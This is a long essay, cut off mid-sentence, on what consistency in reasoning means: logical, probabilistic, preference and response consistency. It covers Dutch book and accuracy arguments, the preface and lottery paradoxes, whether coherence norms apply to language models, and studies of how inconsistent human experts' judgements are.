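# Consistency as a standard for human and machine reasoning

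## What does it mean for reasoning to be consistent?

Consistency is how well a reasoner's beliefs, statements and choices fit together. People judge one another by it partly because it is easy to check from outside. For example, a lawyer who never saw the accident can still catch a witness in a contradiction. Researchers now also test the consistency of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The word covers several requirements, and a reasoner can meet one while failing another.

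Suppose Maria is planning a day out next Monday, and a friend asks her about it. She says that all the museums in town are closed on Mondays, that the Maritime Museum is one of the museums in town, and that it will be open on Monday. She puts the chance of rain at 70% and the chance of it staying dry at 50%. She prefers the museum to the beach and the beach to the castle, but she chooses the castle over the museum when her friend offers her those two. An hour later, he asks whether the Maritime Museum will be shut on Monday, and she says it will.

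### Four senses of consistency

Maria's first three answers are not *logically consistent*. A set of statements is logically consistent if all of them could be true together. Any two of her answers could be true together, but all three could not. The inconsistency alone does not show which answer she should give up. The museum may be closed, or it may make an exception to the rule she remembers. Tests for language models follow the same pattern. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) describes test items generated from databases of facts. For example, a model that accepts that a golden retriever is a dog, and that every dog is a mammal, should also accept that a golden retriever is a mammal.

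Her weather forecast has a different fault. Maria never asserted that it would rain or that it would not, so she has not contradicted herself outright. What she lacks is *probabilistic coherence*: her degrees of belief do not obey the axioms of probability. Those axioms forbid negative probabilities, give a certainty the probability 1, and make the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add. Either it rains or it stays dry, so the two numbers should sum to 100%, and hers sum to 120%. (Philosophers also use "coherence" more broadly. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* it takes in explanatory links between beliefs, with logical consistency as only one ingredient.)

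Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, found Maria's mistake in a language model. They ran simulations in which copies of a model play people who share opinions over a network, and each copy reports the probability that a claim is true. They then rewrote the claim as its opposite, flipped every number in the request to match, and asked again. The two probabilities should sum to 1, but for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, their sum averaged 1.18 across 2,304 cases.

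Maria's choice of outing fails on *preference consistency*, which requires choices to fit a single ranking. She prefers the museum to the beach, the beach to the castle and the castle to the museum, and no ranking can include all three preferences. Her beliefs about the three places might still be faultless. But preferences and probabilities are connected. The philosopher Frank Ramsey held that a person with incoherent degrees of belief ends up preferring a thing to itself under two descriptions, a view that *Probability and Human Rationality* defends in a modified form. For example, Maria gives rain a 70% chance and dry weather a 50% chance. If she values bets at their average payout, a ticket that pays €100 if it rains is worth €70 to her. Holding €100 in cash and a promise to hand over €100 if it stays dry would leave her with the same money in the same weather, but that combination is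 worth only €50 to her because she gives dry weather a 50% chance.

The last answer, about the museum being shut, is a failure of *response stability*, which means giving the same answer when the same question is repeated or reworded. Instability isn't always a fault. If Maria had checked the museum's website in the meantime, her change of mind would have been an improvement. A fair test of stability must therefore ensure that the reasoner learns nothing new between the two questions.

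Reasoning can meet one of these standards without meeting another. If Maria gave the same three clashing answers every time anyone asked, she would be perfectly stable but would still contradict herself. Imel and Qi found something similar in their experiments, where models were fairly steady under rewording but still incoherent. The mismatch between the models' reports on a claim and on its opposite persisted under repeated sampling, and it was two to ten times as large as the change caused by paraphrasing. Imel and Qi also describe a hypothetical case of the reverse, in which a model answers 0.2 or 0.8 at random, with equal chances, both to a claim and to its opposite. Its answers average 0.5 for each, which is coherent, but any single pair has a 50% chance of summing to 0.4 or 1.6 instead of 1.

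### Formal systems, proofs and contradictions

In everyday language, people can escape a contradiction by reinterpreting their words. Maria can say that by "closed" she meant closed in the morning. Logicians prevent this by working in a *formal system*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes as a set of axioms with rules of inference for generating new theorems. The language has to be precise enough for a machine to decide whether a given line is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A *proof* is a finite list of statements, each of them an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines, so a machine can check it line by line.

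In one toy system, every statement has the form "n is even" or "n is not even". The system has one axiom, "0 is even", and one rule: from "n is even", infer "n + 2 is even". The proof that 4 is even takes three lines (0 is even, 2 is even, 4 is even). The system is *sound* because everything it proves is true. It is not *complete*, because a complete system proves either the statement or its denial for every statement in its language, and this one proves neither "3 is even" nor "3 is not even". Adding the axiom "1 is not even" and the rule "from 'n is not even', infer 'n + 2 is not even'" would make it complete.

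A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. A consistent system can still be unsound. If we give the earlier system with the single axiom a bad rule that lets us infer "n + 1 is even" from "n is even", it proves that 3 is even, so it is no longer sound. But it is still consistent, because it never proves a denial at all. A sound system, however, must be consistent, because a statement and its denial can't both be true.

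Mathematicians now use formal systems on a very different scale. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, in practice by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The software mathematicians most often use for this is Lean. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the entire proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it is incomplete, meaning that it can neither prove nor disprove some statements.

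In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, a single contradiction is enough to ruin a system. Grant that the museum is open on Monday and also that it is not open on Monday, and three lines lead to trees on the moon:

1. The museum is open on Monday.
2. So either the museum is open on Monday or there are trees on the moon.
3. But the museum is not open on Monday, so there are trees on the moon.

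The second line follows because an "either/or" statement needs only one true side. The third rules out one side, which leaves the other. Any other sentence could have replaced the one about trees, so everything follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this *explosion*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered the argument in the twelfth century, and nobody in antiquity seems to have endorsed its conclusion.

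The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* includes a joke proof of the Riemann hypothesis from the philosopher Mark Colyvan. The proof states that the set of all sets that are not members of themselves both is and is not a member of itself, and concludes that the Riemann hypothesis is true. No journal would print that, even though the step is valid in classical logic. (Modern set theory avoids the contradiction by not allowing such a set.) Some logicians conclude that explosion is a bad rule, and they have built *paraconsistent* logics without it. These logics must also give up the step in line 3 as a general rule, though people rely on that step constantly, for instance when solving a sudoku.

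There is some reason to accept a logic in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. Niels Bohr's model of the atom had electrons circling the nucleus without losing energy, while the theory of electromagnetism it relied on required them to lose energy. Physicists used the model productively without inferring whatever they liked from it. People in general seem to reason in the same way. Maria's three answers conflict, but she won't conclude from them that there are trees on the moon.

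If a program that checks proofs accepts a proof of a contradiction, it can be made to accept a proof of anything. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture concerns a procedure that Paulson (2026) describes in *Why is it all in the kernel?*: halve a number if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat. Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually reaches 1. The proof checker Lean accepted the disproof, and so did an independent checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that the disproof was worthless because it exploited a missing check in Lean's core. Three days after it was published, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", the statement that is never true, from which both the Collatz conjecture and its denial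 follow. The fault was in the program, not in the logic it was meant to implement, and the developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

Since then Lean has gained an additional checker, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under a human expert's supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that "consistent" here means that everything the checker accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, there is a mathematical structure in which all of it is true at once, which is a technical version of Maria's test of "could all be true together". The proof assumes that set theory is itself consistent.

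### Consistency and accuracy

Suppose Maria now revises her plans using an old guidebook. She reads that the Maritime Museum opens every day, admission is free on Mondays, the tram from the station stops at the door, and the café serves lunch until three. All of this is out of date. The museum now closes on Mondays and charges on every other day, the tram takes another route, and the café is gone. Maria's new beliefs are consistent with each other but all false, whereas two of her three original answers were true, even though the three contradicted each other.

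*Accuracy* is how close beliefs or answers are to the truth, and consistency does not guarantee it. An inconsistent set of statements must contain at least one falsehood, so finding a contradiction always shows that there is an error, though not necessarily where. Finding no contradiction proves very little, because a consistent set can also contain falsehoods.

The same goes for probabilities. Imel and Qi point out that someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question is coherent but almost useless. They measure error as the squared distance between a forecast and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so this person's error is always 0.25, while a forecaster who gives 90% to things that then happen has an error of 0.01. Repairing coherence doesn't necessarily add knowledge either. Maria could average her 70% for rain with the 50% that her other answer implies, giving 60% for rain and 40%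 for dry. Her answers would then add up to 100%, but she would know no more about Monday's weather than before. Imel and Qi tried this repair on three small models. It lowered the error averaged over the two wordings, but by the final round of the simulation, the repaired forecasts had a lower error than the better of the two original wordings for only one model.

Published consistency scores can also depend on whether the answers are correct. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and reworded each one four times, sometimes reversing the right answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. Gu and Chen call the second figure consistency, but it also requires correctness. A model whose answers always implied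 that cats are not mammals, however the question was worded, would be consistent and still fail. Because GPT-5.4-mini answered nearly all the original questions correctly, the gap between its two scores mostly reflects contradictions between its answers. The gap would be much harder to interpret for a weaker model.

A machine-checked proof can fail to establish what its author intended, because the computer checks the statement as written. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it lets all three numbers be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That version would do little harm because nobody could prove it, but a misstatement that is easy to prove is more dangerous. When the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified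 Alpöge's proof, the first item on the list was therefore the statement rather than the proof, and experts in number theory had vetted that statement.

### Norms and benchmarks

There are two ways to use consistency to judge a reasoner. One is to treat it as a *norm*, which reasoning ought to satisfy whether or not anyone manages it. Bayesian epistemology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes as the study of norms governing degrees of belief, uses probabilistic coherence this way. The other is to compare the reasoner with a *benchmark*, a performance that somebody has actually achieved. For a cashier adding up a bill, arithmetic sets the norm, and the error rate of experienced cashiers is a benchmark. A new cashier who makes half as many mistakes as experienced ones beats the benchmark but still falls short of the norm.

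AI researchers often use "benchmark" for the test itself, which makes norms and benchmarks easy to confuse. Gu and Chen's test scores models against a norm, the correct answers, and their results include no human score. GPT-5.4-mini's result of 60.3% therefore shows that it falls well short of perfect logic, but not whether it falls short of people.

The first question is whether people are consistent enough to serve as a benchmark for machines. The second is what value consistency has for a reasoner who cannot compare beliefs directly with the truth. Maria can walk to the museum and try the door, but many beliefs cannot be checked this way. The third is why consistency may be harder to build into a machine than self-reference (a program's ability to refer to or operate on itself), as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued in 1991.

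## Why should a reasoner be consistent, and how consistent?

Maria's forecast for Monday, 70% for rain and 50% for dry weather, adds up to 120%. The error would probably do her no harm, since she would take an umbrella whether or not she corrected it. Philosophers who think she should correct it rely mainly on two arguments. One is that someone could bet with her at those odds and take her money without any risk. The other is that some coherent forecast would be closer to the truth than hers whatever the weather. Both arguments concern degrees of belief and are much weaker for plain beliefs, such as the belief that the museum is closed on Mondays.

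### Bets that lose whatever happens

Ben is 60% sure that it will rain on Monday and 60% sure that it won't. If he values bets at their average payout, he will think €0.60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays €1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays €1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells him both for €1.20. Exactly one ticket will win, so Ben gets back €1 and loses €0.20. A set of bets that are each fair by a person's own odds but together guarantee a loss is called a *Dutch book*. If Ben had been 40% sure of each outcome, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from him for €0.80 and collected €1.

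The trick works against other kinds of incoherence too. Suppose Ben gives each of two football teams a 30% chance of winning the league, but gives a 50% chance that either team wins. The bookmaker sells him a ticket on each team for €0.30 and pays him €0.50 for a ticket that pays out if either team wins. Ben must hand over on the joint ticket whatever he collects on the single tickets, so he ends up €0.10 poorer.

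The general result goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who introduced the word "coherent" for degrees of belief that escape such bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, if a person's betting odds break the axioms of probability, there is a set of bets at those odds that guarantees a loss to one side. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss at odds that obey the axioms. The argument needs both results, because becoming coherent would be no protection if coherent people were exposed to sure losses too.

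Ben loses money only if somebody places the bets. He can refuse, and few people ever meet a bookmaker who knows their degrees of belief. He might even profit, because anyone who bought both tickets from him at his prices would pay €1.20 for a certain €1. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book" and notes that it seems to support incoherence just as well as the Dutch book supports coherence. He resolves the problem by counting every bet that a person would regard as fair or better than fair. A coherent person who gives rain and dry weather 50% each would buy the two tickets at €0.45 each and make a certain €0.10. Coherent people can therefore make sure gains too, but only incoherent people would accept a sure loss.

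The objection remains that avoiding bad bets is a practical aim. If a millionaire offered Ben €100 to stay incoherent, he would have a good practical reason to keep his numbers, but they would be no better as beliefs about Monday's weather. Defenders of the argument reply that the loss is only a symptom of a kind of inconsistency that Ben has even if he never bets. He values a guaranteed euro at €1 as a coin but at €1.20 as two tickets. This version of the argument is about belief again, but it assumes that a pair of tickets is worth the sum of what each is worth alone, and someone who doubts that probabilities have to add up could doubt that too.

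The standard is also very demanding. Its stricter versions require certainty about every necessary truth, including mathematical theorems. A mathematician who was 90% sure of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990 should have been willing to sell, for €0.90, a ticket that paid €1 if the theorem was true. Andrew Wiles has since proved the theorem, so we know this sale was bound to lose her €0.10. Yet 90% was a more sensible response to her evidence than 100%.

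### Closer to the truth in any weather

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce published an argument for coherence that leaves money out. It relies on a measure of error, such as the squared error in Imel and Qi's study, added up over all of a person's beliefs. If it rains, Ben's 60% for rain is off by 0.4 and his 60% for dry weather is off by 0.6, so his error is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the two numbers swap places and the total is the same. Had he said 50% for each, his error would have been 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. Ben can therefore know, before he looks out of the window, that 50–50 is closer to the truth than his own forecast. The same goes for Maria's forecast and the 60–40 split that comes from averaging her two answers:

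| Rain | Dry | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (Ben) | 60% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% (Maria) | 50% | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.32 | 0.72 |

A graph with belief in rain on one axis and belief in dry weather on the other shows why this always works. The truth will be either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between those points. Ben's forecast of (0.6, 0.6) is off the line, so moving to the nearest point on it brings him closer to both ends. From a point already on the line, he can approach one end only by moving away from the other. This is also why the averaging repair that Imel and Qi tried on language models was bound to lower the error averaged over the two wordings.

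According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), the theorem holds not only for squared error but for every continuous measure that is "strictly proper", meaning that a coherent forecaster always expects her own numbers to score best. Without that condition the argument can fail. If we measured error by plain distance instead of its square, Ben's total would be 1 in either weather, and so would the total for 50–50, so he would gain nothing by switching. But under plain distance, somebody who is 70% sure of rain should expect a smaller error from announcing 100%. A measure that rewards exaggeration seems a poor measure of accuracy, so I think it is reasonable to require strict propriety.

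Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised a more awkward problem. Suppose Ben knows that a trick coin has a 70% chance of landing heads. He correctly gives heads 70%, but gives tails 60%. Every forecast that is more accurate than his however the coin lands gives heads some number other than 70%, so he can guarantee an improvement only by abandoning the one number he has evidence for. The obvious correction is to keep 70% for heads and lower tails to 30%, but if the coin lands tails, that forecast has a larger error than his original one (0.98 against 0.65). The accuracy argument gives Ben reason to think that something is wrong with his numbers, but it doesn't reliably show him how to fix them.

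The accuracy argument also assumes that what a person believes has no effect on what happens. For example, a mind reader who controls a lamp could decide to switch it on if Ben gives exactly 80% to "on" and 10% to "off", and otherwise to choose whichever outcome gives his forecast the larger error. Ben's incoherent forecast would then have an error of only 0.05, while any coherent forecast would have an error of at least 0.50. Joyce and Richard Pettigrew, another defender of the argument, accept this exception and restrict the argument to cases without such influence.

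Since nobody is perfectly coherent, it matters whether becoming more coherent is useful. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* discusses Julia Staffel's result that, for any incoherent set of degrees of belief, some nudge towards coherence is guaranteed to improve accuracy and reduce exposure to Dutch books. Konek thinks her argument needs a small change. For example, if Ben moved to 55% for each, his error would fall to 0.505 and his sure loss to €0.10. But not every move towards coherence is guaranteed to improve accuracy. If he moved to 90% for rain and 10% for dry weather, he would be perfectly coherent, but his error would rise to 1.62 if it stayed dry.

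### The preface and the lottery

A person with coherent degrees of belief can still have good grounds for inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a historian writes a book that makes 1,000 claims. She has checked each one and is 99% sure of it, and the claims are independent, so an error in one makes an error in another no more likely. The probability that they are all true is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, and she should expect around ten mistakes. Like many authors, she says in the preface that some errors surely remain. She believes each of the 1,000 claims and also believes that at least one is false, and those 1,001 beliefs can't all be true.

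David Makinson described this *preface paradox* in 1965. It is hard to see which belief the historian should give up. The belief stated in the preface is the best supported, at more than 99.99%, and giving up any claim in the book means giving up something she is 99% sure of. Checking harder would help surprisingly little, because she would have to be 99.93% sure of every claim to have even odds of an error-free book.

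Henry Kyburg's *lottery paradox* has the same structure but doesn't require the claims to be independent. One ticket in a lottery of 1,000 will win, so each has a 99.9% chance of losing. If being 99% sure is enough for belief, Ben should believe of every ticket that it will lose, although he knows that one will win. He could avoid the contradiction by refusing to believe this of any ticket and saying only that each will very probably lose. But then he could hardly believe anything in the historian's book, since every claim in it is less certain than that a given ticket will lose.

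The goal of accuracy doesn't justify requiring full consistency here. Suppose a true belief scores 1 point, a false one loses 9, and having no opinion scores 0. A belief is then worth having on average if its probability is above 90%. Two beliefs that contradict each other always score worse than having no opinion, because at least one is false and their total is at most 1 − 9 = −8. But if Ben believes of each of the 1,000 tickets that it will lose, he is right 999 times and wrong once, so his inconsistent beliefs are certain to score 990 points, far more than having no opinion.

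The scores also give a rough answer to how consistent a reasoner should be. If each error loses 9 points, the argument rules out believing everything in an inconsistent set only when the set has fewer than ten members. If each error loses 99 points, the set must have fewer than 100. However much a person fears error, the argument fails for a large enough lottery. Contradictions among a few beliefs, like Maria's, are therefore much easier to condemn than contradictions spread across a whole book.

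David Christensen concludes that logic constrains degrees of belief, not plain beliefs. The historian's degrees of belief, 99% for each claim and 0.004% for all of them together, satisfy the axioms of probability. She becomes inconsistent only when she turns them into a list of things she believes. I think this describes the paradox correctly, but people need plain beliefs. They tell each other that the museum is closed, and they build proofs and legal cases from premises they take as settled. The historian must not deduce from her 1,000 claims that the book contains no errors. The deduction is valid, but a valid argument from many probable premises can have a very improbable conclusion.

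Gilbert Harman separated logic from reasoning. In his view, logic concerns what follows from what, which doesn't settle what anyone should believe. The belief that the museum is closed implies that the museum is closed or there are trees on the moon, along with endless other trivial claims that nobody should bother to believe. Harman also thought that a person who finds a contradiction but has no time to track down the mistake may reasonably keep the beliefs and avoid drawing conclusions from the contradiction. Most people have no other choice, because checking a large number of beliefs for consistency is very hard.

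Paraconsistent logics resemble this advice in that they stop the historian's contradiction from implying everything. But many of them still let her join separate beliefs into one, so she can join all 1,000 and again conclude that her book is flawless. To resolve the preface paradox, a logic must also restrict that step, and Stanisław Jaśkowski published one in 1948 that does.

Changing the logic can also change what counts as coherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robbie Williams extended the accuracy argument to non-classical logics. If a statement and its denial can both be true, their probabilities may add up to more than 100%, as long as the excess equals the probability that both are true. Ben could then defend his 60% and 60% by giving a 20% chance to a drizzle so fine that it both is and isn't rain, though few people would take that defence seriously for the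 weather.

### Is consistency a reason in itself?

The arguments from betting and accuracy recommend consistency for the sake of something else. Niko Kolodny argued in 2005 that no one has a reason to be consistent as such. Suppose Maria finds a notice on the door that the museum will be open this Monday. The notice is her reason for giving up the rule that all museums close on Mondays. The fact that her beliefs will then be consistent seems to give her no additional reason.

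Treating consistency as a reason can also have absurd results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* uses the example of Ava, who believes that she ought to extinguish all human life. She would be more consistent if she also intended to do it, so if consistency always supplied a reason, she would have a reason to plan mass murder. The usual reply is that consistency only forbids having the belief without the intention, so Ava can just as well drop the belief. Critics then ask us to suppose that she is psychologically unable to drop it. Forming the intention is now her only way of being consistent, so she again seems to have a reason to form it, unless we deny that a reason for an end is always a reason for the necessary means.

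Some philosophers have tried to say what consistency is good for. Michael Bratman, for instance, connects it with governing one's own life, but it is hard to explain why every inconsistency, however small, should interfere with that. Others think consistency needs no further justification, a view Kolodny regards as a kind of fetishism.

Alex Worsnip defends consistency against Kolodny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Structural Rationality*, he considers it unfair to demand a single reason to be rational in general. It is enough that each combination that rationality forbids has some reason against it. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip (2021) also argue that this kind of rationality differs from responding correctly to reasons. Worsnip suggests that consistency guides how people deliberate. Once Maria sees that her three beliefs clash, she should stop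 treating "keep all three" as an option, and she can then use her evidence to choose among the remaining options.

I find this convincing for Maria but not for the historian, who should keep all 1,001 of her beliefs. Kolodny's view also leaves out the case where Maria has no notice to read. The clash then shows that at least one of her beliefs is false, which gives her a reason to investigate even if consistency has no value of its own.

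### What incoherence costs

If incoherence is as dangerous as the Dutch book suggests, psychologists should have found people who are harmed by it. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) looked for such people in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, starting with victims of the *money pump*, the equivalent of the Dutch book for preferences. Maria, whose preferences among her three outings run in a circle, might pay a little for each swap until she ran out of money. Their literature search found 107 articles, none of which showed anyone being exploited repeatedly in this way.

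Preference reversals are another kind of inconsistency. Offered a choice between a lottery ticket with a likely small prize and one with an unlikely large prize, many people choose the likely prize but put a higher price on the other ticket. Suppose someone prices the first ticket at $3 and the second at $5. A trader can sell her the $5 ticket, swap it for the $3 ticket she prefers, and buy that back for $3, leaving her $2 poorer. Of 1,036 articles reviewed, only four tested whether people actually paid such a cost. In one of these experiments, by Cherry and colleagues, the rate of reversals started at 33%, fell by half after three rounds of such trading, and was below 5% after the ninth.

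Arkes and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that incoherence does people much harm, or that people fail to learn when it does. They admit that this doesn't show incoherence is harmless, since researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test. The trading experiments also give the Dutch book argument some support. Participants became more consistent once somebody was exploiting them, so the threat of exploitation matters in markets, even if it rarely does elsewhere.

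Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer studied 125 academics, almost all of them economists, and found zero correlation between how consistent their beliefs about prostate cancer screening were and how well those beliefs matched the medical evidence. The most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. This is only one study, but it doesn't conflict with Joyce's theorem, which compares an incoherent person with a corrected version of the same person, not with other people. In an example from Arkes and colleagues, someone who gives a 1% chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 99% chance that it doesn't is coherent, but is much further from the truth than an incoherent person who gives 99.9% and 1%. The South African government delayed treatment because of a belief like the coherent person's, and an estimated 330,000 people died as a result.

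Sometimes a person with limited time has to choose between consistency and good decisions. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* illustrates this with a car buyer. If she always takes the cheapest car with an automatic gearbox, her choices will be consistent, but she will accept a much more dangerous car to save a few dollars. A better rule is to choose by safety rating when prices differ by less than $1,000, and by price otherwise. Suppose car A costs $19,000 and has four stars, car B costs $18,600 and has two and a half, and car C costs $17,800 and has one. She picks A over B and B over C because they are safer, but C over A because it is $1,200 cheaper, so her choices are inconsistent. With unlimited patience she could avoid this by working out exactly how much each star is worth to her, but for most purchases that isn't worth the trouble.

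### Do the same norms bind language models?

The accuracy argument applies only to a reasoner that aims at the truth. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) use this point to ask whether norms of coherence apply to language models. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she falls short of a standard that applies to her, but a toaster isn't irrational, because no such standard applies to it.

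Developers first train a language model to predict how text continues. Hofweber and colleagues grant that such a model may represent the world internally, but they deny that this is enough for belief. Imagining also represents things, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false, whereas a false belief is defective. The internal states of a model trained only on text are good or bad depending on how well they help predict that text. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, but the text they write is full of them, and a model that learned to reproduce them would predict the text well.

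Most chatbots go through further training, in which human raters may reward truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues argue that truth then becomes part of what the model's internal states are for, so those states can count as beliefs, and both logical consistency and Joyce's argument apply to them. One weakness, which they acknowledge, is that raters reward what they *think* is true. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems, where the reward depends much less on anyone's opinion.

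Applying Joyce's argument to a model requires a measure of how strongly the model believes something. One proposal is to ask the model whether a claim is true and compare the total probability of the ways of saying yes with that of the ways of saying no. If yes answers have a probability of 54%, no answers 6% and evasive replies 40%, the model's degree of belief is 54 ÷ (54 + 6), or 90%. Under this definition, a model's degrees of belief in a claim and in its denial can add up to more than 100%, so incoherence remains possible. The method takes answers at face value, so it doesn't work for a model that lies.

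Even if the norms apply, it is hard to tell whether a model is violating them. A chatbot that contradicts itself may be irrational, or it may be imitating contradictory text, as it was originally trained to do. To separate these explanations, Hofweber and colleagues trained a new model on partly artificial text whose coherence they controlled. The model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in the text. They take this largely as a sign that the norms have some effect, but a model that merely copied its data would do the same.

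People who rely on a chatbot may not care how this debate turns out. A calculator that gives two answers to the same sum is faulty even though it has no beliefs, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that "rational" can mean only that a system works as it should. Developers could also train models directly for coherence. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a training objective based on Dutch books. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, such training alone would not give a model beliefs, because a model can be coherent without aiming at the truth.

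## How consistent are people's judgements and beliefs?

Maria told her friend that the museum would be open on Monday, and an hour later she told him it would be shut. Everyone sometimes contradicts themselves like this. Before using people as a benchmark for machines, we need to know how often they are inconsistent, which depends heavily on the kind of consistency.

### The same case twice

The simplest way to measure response stability is to give experts a case they have already judged, without telling them they have seen it before. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, did this with 72 fingerprint examiners. Each examiner compared pairs of prints, one of the kind police find at a crime scene and one taken from a known person, and decided whether they came from the same finger, came from different fingers,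 or were too unclear to tell. About seven months later, each examiner received 25 of the same pairs. Examiners repeated 89% of their correct matches and 91% of their correct decisions that the prints came from different fingers.

Most of the changes were between a definite answer and no answer. Of 265 correct matches, examiners withdrew 20 without reaching a new conclusion and reversed only nine. Ulery and colleagues attribute much of the instability to borderline cases. Suppose an examiner declares a match whenever the resemblance seems to score at least 70 out of 100. If a pair seems like a 71 to her in March and a 69 in October, that slight change in her impression changes her answer. The data fit this explanation well. For 257 of the matching pairs, examiners all agreed at first about whether they could declare a match, and on the retest someone changed their mind about only two of these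 pairs. Examiners had initially disagreed about the other 132 pairs, and someone changed their mind about 44 of them.

On the preliminary question of whether a fingerprint was clear enough to identify anyone, examiners repeated 92% of their decisions when retested within days and 90% when retested after seven months, so their standards did not drift much.

Examiners repeated their mistakes much less often than their correct decisions. When they had wrongly said that two matching prints came from different fingers, they made the same mistake again only 30% of the time. A second look by the same examiner would have caught about 70% of these errors, and Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have caught 81%. The pairs were chosen to be difficult, so examiners may be more consistent on easier ones, although most participants considered the prints representative of their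 casework.

Wine judges often score the same wine differently. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) tested 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four tasted a series of 30 wines, including three glasses poured from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges kept all their scores for that wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave it scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

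The third glass of a wine may not taste like the first to a judge who has drunk twenty others in between, whereas a fingerprint looks the same each time. This may excuse the judges, but the winemaker's medal still depends on when the judge reached the glass. Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. According to *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, few judges at a major competition passed a test that required similar scores for identical wines, and many of those who failed had vast professional experience.

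In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a related test, the *noise audit*, in which several professionals judge the same case independently. At one insurance company, executives expected the prices set by two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. This audit measured disagreement between underwriters, and each of them could still have quoted the same price for the same case every time. But people often disagree with each other on the same cases where they are inconsistent themselves. Most disagreements between fingerprint examiners were about prints on which examiners also changed their own minds. When the prints came from different fingers, examiners disagreed with their own earlier judgements about 70% as often as they disagreed with a colleague's.

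### Preferences that run in a circle

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to produce circular preferences like Maria's. Eight students chose between pairs of gambles from a series of five, which ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00. From each gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents. The students saw each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, mixed with other choices so they wouldn't remember their earlier answers.

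Tversky suspected that people choosing between gambles ignore small differences in the chance of winning and take the bigger prize, but take the better chance when the difference is large. Someone who follows this rule prefers each gamble in the series to the next, but the last to the first. The car buyer who looked at safety first, and at price only when the gap was large, had circular preferences for the same reason. Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if she chose it at least half the time, and by that measure several students had circular preferences.

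Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that counting majorities in this way can make a consistent person look inconsistent. Suppose Maria has three moods, each equally common, and a perfectly good ranking in each:

- In the first mood, she prefers the museum to the beach and the beach to the castle.
- In the second, she prefers the beach to the castle and the castle to the museum.
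- In the third, she prefers the castle to the museum and the museum to the beach.

Suppose that over many weekends a woman chooses the museum over the beach, the beach over the castle, and the castle over the museum, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a circle, even if her preferences are never circular on any one weekend.

A mixture of moods can't explain everything, however. Suppose she chooses the museum over the beach 90% of the time and the beach over the castle 90% of the time. Each of those preferences is absent on at most 10% of occasions, so she must have both on at least 80% of them. Whenever she has both, a consistent ranking also puts the museum above the castle. If she chooses the museum over the castle only 70% of the time, some of her preferences must have been circular. In general, if x, y and z are any three options and P(x over y) is how often she chooses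 x over y, then changing moods alone can never make

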